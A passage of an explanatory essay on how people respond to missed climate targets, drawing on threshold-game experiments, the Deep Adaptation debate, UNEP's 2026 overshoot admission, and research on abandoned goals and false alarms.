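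The warning in that experiment did not change the average threshold. Real news is sometimes worse, as when scientists lowered their estimate of the threshold for coral reefs. In the 2026 experiment, two sets of groups therefore started with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens and learned at half-time that they would have to pay much more than expected. One set was told that the threshold was now between 135 and 165 tokens, and the other that it was between 145 and 155.

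| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that paid at least 100 | Groups that paid at least 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | Not compared |
| 50–150 | 80% | Not compared |
| Exactly 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 96% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

(The paper gives 90% for the first column of the fifth row, but 25 groups cannot produce that figure. Its significance test fits 24 groups out of 25, or 96%.)

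Players who received the warnings contributed far more than those who received none. Learning that the danger was closer than they had thought did not make them give up, although critics of alarm might have expected it to. But only about a third of the warned groups reached 150 tokens, hardly more than the 28% among groups that faced an uncertain high threshold from the beginning. Even 150 tokens did not guarantee safety, because the computer could still draw a higher threshold.

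The late start explains part of this. The model predicts that a group cooperating well will have paid 60 tokens by half-time. Such a group needed another 90 to reach 150, and the rules allowed its five players to pay at most 100 in the last five rounds. If one player stopped paying, the other four could add only 80, leaving the group at 140. The warning therefore left almost no room for anyone to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg made the same point about the climate in 2014, writing that early-warning signals "arrive late" and may leave few immediate options besides adaptation and geoengineering.

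### Where groups paid more than self-interest predicts

If their members were purely self-interested, groups with an uncertain threshold of 50 to 150 tokens would have contributed about 66. Instead, 80% of these groups contributed at least 100, and the totals were consistent with the group optimum of 119. Groups with a threshold between 100 and 200 also contributed more than the self-interested prediction of 107, in line with the cooperative prediction of 144.

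These results weaken the claim that cooperation collapses whenever a threshold is uncertain. At the lower threshold, groups that knew it was exactly 100 did not pay significantly more than groups that knew only the range. Hurlstone and colleagues attribute this to their range being narrower than in earlier games with repeated rounds, such as the $0 to $240 range in their own previous experiment. If players aim for what is best for the group, they should pay more than 100 when the range is 50 to 150, to leave a margin of safety.

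The repeated rounds may have helped too. Barrett and Dannenberg's players made a single decision, so they had to take the others' pledges on trust. Players in the 2026 experiment could see for nine rounds whether the others were paying, and could revise their pledges halfway through. The revised proposals and pledges predicted what groups later paid, but those made before the first round did not.

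After the warnings, payments moved towards the self-interested prediction. The narrower range had raised that prediction, so the shift does not show that players became more selfish. With a threshold between 145 and 155, the prediction is about 153 tokens if players act out of self-interest and 155 if they act for the good of the group, so payments could hardly show which motive players had.

### What groups do when failure looks certain

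None of these warnings was about a threshold already out of reach, but a group can miss its chance by paying too little early on. In the 2026 game, a group that had paid less than 35 tokens by half-time could not have reached even 135. Any further payment would have been wasted, so a self-interested player would have stopped paying, for the same reason as the rational fatalist who thinks he must already have HIV.

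*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) reports the nearest test of how people actually behave. In it, 351 students in Kunming, China, played a game in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Each student started with 40 units, and a group would reach its target if every member contributed 2 units per round. If a group missed the target, there was a 50% chance that its members would lose everything they had left.

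Half the groups played without communicating. In the others, players answered up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target and whether they wanted the group to pay more. They then saw how the majority had answered.

| Group size | Reached the target without questions | Reached the target with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
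| 7 | Over 30% | Over 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

In groups that failed without communication, a small early shortfall usually kept growing, and players who had been paying their fair share began to pay nothing as the rounds went by. Most of these groups ended further from the target than failed groups would have if their players had paid at random. Groups that failed despite communicating kept paying, and they typically missed the target by a small amount. Wang and colleagues conclude that communication stopped people from giving up. They found much the same in two further experiments, with 126 people from northern China and 112 from 33 countries.

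This is the best laboratory evidence that people may give up as failure approaches, and also that they needn't. But it has some weaknesses as a test of "too late":

- Wang and colleagues report the average course of groups that failed. They do not separate groups that could no longer reach the target from those that were merely unlikely to.
- Some of the players who seemed to give up may never have meant to pay. The free riders paid 0.77 units a round on average, and this declined only slightly during the game.
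- The groups without communication never saw the questions. Being asked whether the group would succeed might have kept some players trying, whatever the others answered.

Groups in this game also did as well on average by giving up as by succeeding. A player who paid her fair share in a successful group kept 20 units. If nobody paid anything, she had an even chance of keeping 40 units or nothing, an average of 20. Players who gave up together avoided the worst outcome, which was to pay almost enough and still fail.

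People seem to persist more when they have more to lose. Manfred Milinski and colleagues, who devised this kind of game in 2008, varied the chance that a group would lose everything if it missed a target of €120. Cloos and Greiff (2021), in *Combating Climate Change*, report that with a 10% chance of loss, no group reached the target, and groups paid €73 on average. With a 50% chance, one group in ten succeeded and the average was €92. With a 90% chance, half the groups succeeded and the average was €118. According to the 2016 review, the groups that failed at 90% came close even though players could not communicate, so they evidently had not given up halfway. The students in Kunming may therefore have stopped paying partly because they had so little to gain by succeeding.

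Cloos and Greiff ask how people who have protected the climate behave once they can no longer reach the threshold, but their experiment mainly tested whether groups do worse when players can take money out of the common account as well as pay in. Fewer of these groups reached the threshold, though the difference could be due to chance. The option to take money out would make their game a harsher test of "too late" than the others, because a player who thinks the target is lost can take money the group has already paid in, rather than just stop paying. A government that reopened coal mines after deciding that the 1.5 °C target was lost would be doing something similar.

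All these games also leave out what matters most after a real threshold has been crossed, which is how much can still be saved. Once a group in these games has missed its only threshold, further payments save nothing. Among the failed groups in Kunming, those that kept hoping paid more than those that gave up, and ended up with less. With the climate, efforts that narrowly fall short still prevent much of the harm. To find out whether people mistake missing one threshold for losing everything, researchers would need a game with a second threshold that players could still reach after missing the first.

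### How closely the games resemble climate negotiations

Hurlstone and colleagues tentatively compare their threshold of 100 tokens with the 2 °C limit and the threshold of 150 with 1.5 °C. They warn against taking the comparison too literally, because nobody knows whether staying below 1.5 °C would cost countries three-quarters of what they have, or how the uncertainty in the game compares with the uncertainty governments face.

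The stakes in real negotiations are larger than in the experiments, and of a different kind. A player in the 2026 experiment decided only for herself and could lose at most £20, while keeping a separate fee whatever happened. A negotiator answers to voters and industries at home, and may leave office long before an ice sheet melts. Players also suffer any loss within the hour. In an experiment by Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues that the 2016 review describes, 70% of groups reached the target when players would receive their reward the next day, and 36% did when they had to wait seven weeks. No group succeeded when the reward was money for planting trees, which would mostly benefit future generations.

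Most players in these games start with equal amounts of money and face equal risks, unlike countries. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues made two players in each group of six richer than the other four. When the rich players faced the greater risk, 75% of groups reached the target, compared with 13% when the poor players did. Climate change is closer to the second case, in which the poor face the greater risk. But in a game by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, letting players announce what they intended to pay raised the success rate of unequal groups from 20% to 60%, mainly because rich players could signal early that they would pay more.

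The experiments resemble real negotiations most closely in how pledges fall short. In a 2016 experiment modelled on the Paris Agreement, Barrett and Dannenberg had players propose a target, pledge a contribution and then rate one another's efforts. Groups proposed less than they needed for safety, pledged less than they had proposed, and paid less than they had pledged. The ratings raised payments only slightly. According to the 2016 review, countries' pledges before Paris would likewise have fallen short, limiting warming to about 2.7 °C rather than 2 °C.

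Some differences from the laboratory may make cooperation easier for governments. Countries deal with one another for decades and on many subjects, so they can punish a country that breaks its promises, which anonymous players could not do. Barrett and Dannenberg describe a tipping point as a punishment imposed by nature, which deters people only if they know roughly when it will fall. Otherwise, governments have to create their own deterrent. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Negotiators can write a similar penalty into a treaty and say exactly when it applies, without waiting for scientists to locate a threshold.

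## Missed targets and the case for admitting that some losses cannot be prevented

People who miss a climate target still have something left to save, unlike players in a threshold game who miss the threshold. Some writers think people will save more if they first admit what they have lost. These writers can be as gloomy about the climate as doomists, but they believe bad news can free people to act.

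### Deep Adaptation

Jem Bendell's *Deep Adaptation* (2018) is the most widely read version of this argument. Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, wrote it for an academic journal. The reviewers wanted major changes, and one asked him not to dishearten readers. He published it through his university instead, and people downloaded it more than half a million times within a year.

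In 2018 Bendell called the collapse of society inevitable in the near term. His 2020 edition says "likely, inevitable or already unfolding", though he still personally expects it. By collapse he means an uneven end to people's normal ways of finding food, shelter, security and meaning. His case for saying so in public runs roughly as follows:

1. Climate change will severely disrupt societies within readers' lifetimes, whatever anyone now does.
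2. Many environmental professionals cannot admit this, because their jobs and their self-respect depend on the belief that they are making progress. They keep busy with work that changes little, such as corporate sustainability reports.
3. People who give up that belief will grieve, but they can then ask what is still worth doing.
4. Experts who hide the danger to protect public morale therefore delay useful work.

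Bendell compares the experience to a terminal diagnosis, after which some people see themselves and the world in a new way. He offers four questions for those who reach that point.

| Theme | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | What do we most want to keep? | Choosing which shared values a community will try to preserve |
| Relinquishment | What must we let go of to avoid making matters worse? | Moving away from exposed coasts |
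| Restoration | What can we bring back? | Eating what is in season |
| Reconciliation | With what and whom can we make peace? | Facing death without acting out of panic |

He still wants people to cut emissions, and he calls that work "more critical than ever" because nobody can locate the point of no return until it has passed.

The argument is strongest without the claim that collapse is inevitable. Suppose a coastal village can afford either a sea wall or a move inland. The wall saves 100 units of what the villagers value if it holds and nothing if it fails, while moving saves 60 units for certain. If p is the chance that the wall holds, it is the better choice only if

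p × 100 > 60, so p > 0.6

If the wall has a 30% chance of holding but officials who fear despair let people believe it is 80%, the villagers build the wall and save 30 units on average, half of the 60 they would have saved by moving. They also lose out if the wall has an 80% chance and they believe it has 30%, because they move and save 60 units instead of 80. Admitting a loss helps only if the loss is unavoidable, so the case for doing so depends heavily on whether Bendell has the science right.

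### The dispute over Bendell's science

Some of Bendell's sharpest critics also belonged to the climate movement. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) wrote *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* as scientists and members of Extinction Rebellion and other climate groups. They agree that there is an emergency and that some form of collapse is plausible if governments fail to act. But they deny that anyone has shown collapse to be inevitable. Bendell answered their criticisms point by point.

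| Subject | Bendell in 2018 | Nicholas and colleagues | Bendell's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice | An ice-free summer, likely within a few years, would add 50% to the warming from human carbon dioxide | Ice-free summers would add about 0.15 °C; an effect as large as he describes would need an ice-free Arctic all year | Admits the mistake, but says one ice-free summer makes more of them likely |
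| Arctic methane | A catastrophic release from the seabed cannot be ruled out | Permafrost and the seabed emit 2–10 million tonnes a year, and fossil fuels about 100 million | Says he reviewed several studies and never concluded that a release would happen |
| Non-linear change | Such changes may well be unstoppable | A child's growth is non-linear too, and it stops | Says sea level will not behave like an epidemic that people can bring under control |
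| How societies would collapse | Describes hunger and violence, but not how they would come about | No argument connects the warming to the collapse | Admits the gap and refers readers to other authors |

The critics have a much stronger case on the physics. Bendell's 2020 edition still cites projections of more than 6 °C of warming by 2100, while current policies lead to about 2.6 °C. He was closer to the truth about the 1.5 °C limit. He relied on studies that projected the world would cross it between about 2026 and 2030. By his account, the IPCC had at the time put the chance of crossing it by 2030 at 17%. But crossing 1.5 °C early is far less severe than the end of organised society.

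### Do people who expect collapse keep working?

Nicholas and colleagues also think that Deep Adaptation discourages people, because if governments are about to fall, there is little point in getting arrested to change their policies. They cite Mayer and Smith's finding that people who consider climate change unstoppable do less about it. Yet they concede that Deep Adaptation has the opposite effect on some readers, who are relieved to hear someone else say that the official response is hopelessly inadequate.

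Bendell replies that people who expect collapse do take part in civil disobedience, and he speaks of "the power of having nothing to lose", but he gives no figures. He also cites the 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, but most of its experiments warned people about dangers they could still avoid, so it is weak evidence of how people react when told of a danger they cannot avoid. His most direct evidence is that his own mature students became more creative, and neither apathetic nor depressed, when he asked them to treat collapse as inevitable. They did this in a supportive group that first spent time in nature together, and someone reading the paper alone does not have that support.

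Joost de Moor, a political scientist, found some independent support for Bendell in a 2021 study of climate activists in five European cities. Many of them thought it was too late to prevent catastrophe, but their groups still campaigned mainly for emissions cuts. Because the study covered only active campaigners, it cannot show how many other people reached the same conclusion and gave up.

The American activist Margaret Killjoy makes a similar argument in *Beyond Climate Optimism, Beyond Climate Pessimism* (2026). She thinks the world is in deep trouble and wants people to take that as their starting point. In her view, optimists who trust that someone is handling the problem and fatalists who think nothing can be done both avoid responsibility.

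### "Fail better"

In *Climate communication is irrationally hopeful* (2026), the German journalist Theresa Leisgang and Gerriet Schwen, a researcher turned organiser, call on campaigners to admit failure. They write that "One point five" was not a successful campaign and that people now need to learn to "fail better". They reject the assumption that only hopeful stories move people, which they think reflects too low an opinion of human nature. As evidence, they cite the writer Rebecca Solnit's account of strangers organising help for one another after earthquakes and other disasters.

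Those survivors could see what their neighbours needed and provide it the same day, whereas a reader of bad climate news has to work out what would help. Leisgang and Schwen's history is also shaky. They date the phrase "nuclear winter" to the 1960s and credit it with bringing people into the anti-nuclear movement, but scientists coined it in 1983, after the great freeze marches. They are also wrong that the world is in the worst case climate scientists have modelled, which is far hotter than 2.6 °C.

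Their practical proposal does not depend on any of this. They want people to stop asking whether they have won or lost and to count small successes, down to "every 0.0000001 degree". That sounds like a figure of speech, but it is a real quantity. At 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, it corresponds to

0.0000001 × 1,000,000,000,000 / 0.45 ≈ 222,000 tonnes

If a heat pump saves 40 tonnes over its life, a town can prevent that much warming by installing about 5,600 of them.

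Leisgang and Schwen also quote Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and later president, who described hope as the certainty that something makes sense however it turns out. People can keep this kind of hope after any number of missed targets. But it also gives them less reason to check whether their work is effective, and a campaigner who never checks may spend years on something useless.

### How 2030 became a deadline

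The IPCC reported in October 2018 that emissions had to fall by almost half by 2030 to hold warming to 1.5 °C. On the day the report came out, the *Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people feared the world would end in twelve years if nobody dealt with climate change. In July a BBC article shortened the time to 18 months, on the grounds that governments would have to take the decisive political steps by the end of 2020.

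People came to treat 2030, a milestone on the way to a target, as the date of a catastrophe. Several scientists who wrote the IPCC report objected. James Skea, who co-chaired one of the IPCC's working groups, told the Associated Press that the world would get worse as it got hotter, "but there is no cliff edge". Myles Allen of Oxford University asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030, since bad things were already happening and every half a degree mattered. *No Scientific Cliff Edge Of 12 Years To Save Planet* (2019), by the blogger Robert Walker, pointed out that even in the IPCC's example of a very bad outcome, the world grows enough food for everyone until 2100, though the supply is less secure.

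The cost of missing such a deadline is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose the world holds its emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year for five years and then follows the original schedule. The delay adds 200 billion tonnes, and therefore

200 × 0.45 / 1,000 = 0.09 °C

That is a serious loss, about 2.5 of the 100 units in the earlier ten-threshold example, but someone who believed the headline would expect to lose nearly everything.

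At least one well-known deadline has expired. In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, started a 100-month countdown to save the climate. It ran out in December 2016, less than two years before Thunberg's first strike. This clearly did not stop the movement from growing, but many of the school strikers were small children when the countdown began and may never have heard of it.

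### Two announcements of loss

In October 2025 the *Global Tipping Points* report, the work of 160 scientists in 23 countries, said that warm-water coral reefs were crossing their tipping point, which meant that a loss people had hoped to prevent had begun. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, disagreed. He accepted that reefs were in decline but told the *Guardian* that some might remain viable even at 2 °C of warming.

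The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) made a broader admission on 2 September 2026. According to Mogensen (2026), in *U.N. admits exceeding 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is ‘unavoidable’*, UNEP expects the world to pass the limit within a few years and to peak at 1.8 °C even in an optimistic scenario. Health Policy Watch explains why it gave up on the alternative. Only one path would have stayed within the remaining carbon budget, with emissions falling steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031. Starting from about 42 billion tonnes a year, that allows a total of

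½ × 42 × 6 = 126 billion tonnes

which is three years of emissions at the present rate.

Eos calls this the first time that UNEP had described staying below 1.5 °C as impossible rather than unlikely. Anne Olhoff, the lead author of UNEP's previous emissions report, had already said of passing that limit that "we can no longer totally avoid it", as Dawn reported, so the change was smaller than it sounded. But less than a year earlier, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, had told governments that the goal might still be within reach. *Limiting Global Warming to 1.5 Degrees Celsius Is No Longer Feasible* (Dalban, 2026) describes another UN report, from October 2026, that reached the same conclusion as UNEP.

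When UNEP announced that warming would exceed 1.5 °C, it tried not to encourage people to give up. Its director, Inger Andersen, said in Fortune (2026) that 1.5 °C "is still the goal", but that the world must now bring warming back down to it. In PBS News' *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says* (2026), Richard Betts, who co-wrote the report, called it a "reality check" and said people could still do a lot to limit warming.

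Bill Hare, a climate scientist who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, feared that UNEP's report on climate overshoot would discourage people. In Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), he accepts UNEP's admission of overshoot but objects that the report said too little about how to reverse it. It mentioned phasing out fossil fuels only once, in passing, and gave little space to studies in which very fast emissions cuts bring warming back well below 1.5 °C by 2100. His complaint fits research on fear appeals, which found that frightening messages worked better when they also gave people reason to think the remedy would work.

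Killjoy heard three reactions to the UNEP report. Some people were angry that the UN had given up, some said nothing could be done, and others felt sure that its plan would succeed. She does not say how common each was, and nobody seems to have published a survey of how either announcement affected the public. The closest evidence is Ross's finding that frustration, helplessness and anxiety were the most common reactions to David Suzuki's "it's too late".

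Ipsos could soon provide better evidence of whether fatalism has grown. In its poll of 31 countries in early 2026, before UNEP's announcement, 25% agreed that it was too late to do anything. If Ipsos asks the same question in early 2027, the two results can be compared. The comparison will not show what caused any change, since 2026 also brought a summer of deadly heat and floods.

### The "what-the-hell effect"

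Psychologists know more about what happens when people break their own limits. In 1975 Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave 45 women students zero, one or two milkshakes, then asked them to taste ice cream and eat as much as they liked. Women who did not usually restrict their eating ate about 205 grams after no milkshake and 110 after two. Those who usually dieted ate more after two milkshakes, about 165 grams compared with 100 after none. The milkshake had ruined their diet for the day, so they saw no reason to hold back. Herman and his colleague Janet Polivy named this the "what-the-hell effect".

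People can abandon a limit simply because they believe they have broken it. In an experiment that Polivy, Herman and Rajbir Deo published in 2010, everyone ate a slice of pizza of the same size, but some thought theirs was bigger than other people's. Dieters who thought so ate more biscuits afterwards. By analogy, an announcement that the world has missed its target could affect people even though the temperature is the same as it was the day before.

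The effect is less dependable outside the laboratory. When Janet Tomiyama and colleagues had women record what they ate in everyday life, those who broke their diets did not then overeat. Winona Cochran and Abraham Tesser argued in 1996 that the effect occurs mostly with short-term goals, and more with goals to avoid something than with goals to achieve something. The 1.5 °C limit is a goal to avoid something, but it is also very long-term.

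The comparison with dieting is also imperfect because a dieter breaks her own rule and enjoys the ice cream, whereas no single person breaks the 1.5 °C limit and most people gain nothing when it is broken. The analogy fits a government better, since a minister who never wanted to close a coal mine may welcome the news that the target has been missed, much as an inactive person may welcome the belief that it is too late to act.

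One remedy for dieters may also apply to climate targets. In 2017 Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu compared people who had to complete a task seven days a week, people who had to do it five days a week, and people who had to do it seven days a week but could skip two days in an emergency. Just over half of the last group reached their goal, compared with about a fifth of the first and a quarter of the second. People kept going after a lapse because the plan had allowed for one. UNEP's path of "overshoot, peak and decline" also allows for a lapse, but UNEP proposed it only when the world was about to pass the limit, so the allowance may look more like an excuse than a reserve set aside in advance.

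### False alarms and later warnings

People who expected a catastrophe in 2030 may stop believing climate scientists if they see nothing unusual on 1 January 2031. In *The biggest mistakes in climate communications, part 2*, Bendell reminds readers that a wolf did come at the end of the fable about the boy who cried wolf. The villagers had stopped listening by then, which is why false alarms matter.

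The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that deaths were 12 to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for the tornado's strength and other factors. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, the false-alarm rate in people's counties did not predict whether they took shelter. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) also found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people in the Carolinas left home before a hurricane.

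In an experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice they were given. Telling them the probability of frost improved their decisions and led them to follow the advice more often.

The storm research does not show how much trust people would lose after a failed climate deadline. A tornado warning is over within the hour, people learn whether it was right, and they hear so many that one mistake matters little. A climate deadline takes a decade to expire, and nobody can tell by watching the Greenland ice sheet whether it has crossed its threshold. The research still suggests that scientists would do better to state a probability, such as the chance that an ice sheet tips at a given temperature, than to lower their estimates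 slightly to sound less alarming.

### A single limit or a scale

Many scientists now prefer to say that every tenth of a degree counts. Andrew Weaver of the University of Victoria told Fortune that 1.5 °C is not "some magical climate cliff". Climate Matters similarly argues for talking about overshoot instead of tipping points. Some losses after an overshoot are permanent, but returning to 1.5 °C is still better than staying above it. Mitigation therefore remains worthwhile, and it is worth more the earlier it happens.

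A limit is useful while people can still meet it. Eric Allen and colleagues (2017) examined nearly ten million marathon times and found that far more runners finish just under four hours than just over. Some of them must have pushed themselves harder to beat the round number. A scale with no marked limit would not have prompted that effort, and it also gives voters no date or number they can use to accuse a government of failing.

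Once people have missed a limit, however, it may distort their judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from choices about money that a loss feels bad in proportion to its size raised to the power of 0.88, so each further loss hurts less than the one before. If people judged warming this way, with 1.5 °C as the starting point, then

felt loss = (T − 1.5)^0.88

The step from 1.5 to 1.6 °C would then feel like 0.13 and the step from 2.5 to 2.6 °C like 0.09. The first would seem about one and a half times as bad as the second, although the second may well do as much damage. A scale that starts from today's temperature would have the same bias, but people could move the starting point each year. Marathon runners seem to do something similar. Their times also bunch just under four and a half hours, which suggests that runners who cannot break four hours often aim for four and a half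 instead.

No one seems to have run a randomized experiment that describes 1.5 °C to some people as a limit and to others as a point on a scale, then tells them all that the world will pass it. In a related study of weight loss, Maura Scott and Stephen Nowlis (2013) found that people were more willing to take up a goal again if it had been a range, such as two to four pounds, than if it had been a single number, such as three. The Paris Agreement contains such a range. Governments that fail to hold warming to 1.5 °C are still bound by their promise to keep it well below 2 °C, and UNEP's most optimistic peak of 1.8 °C would arguably fulfil that promise.
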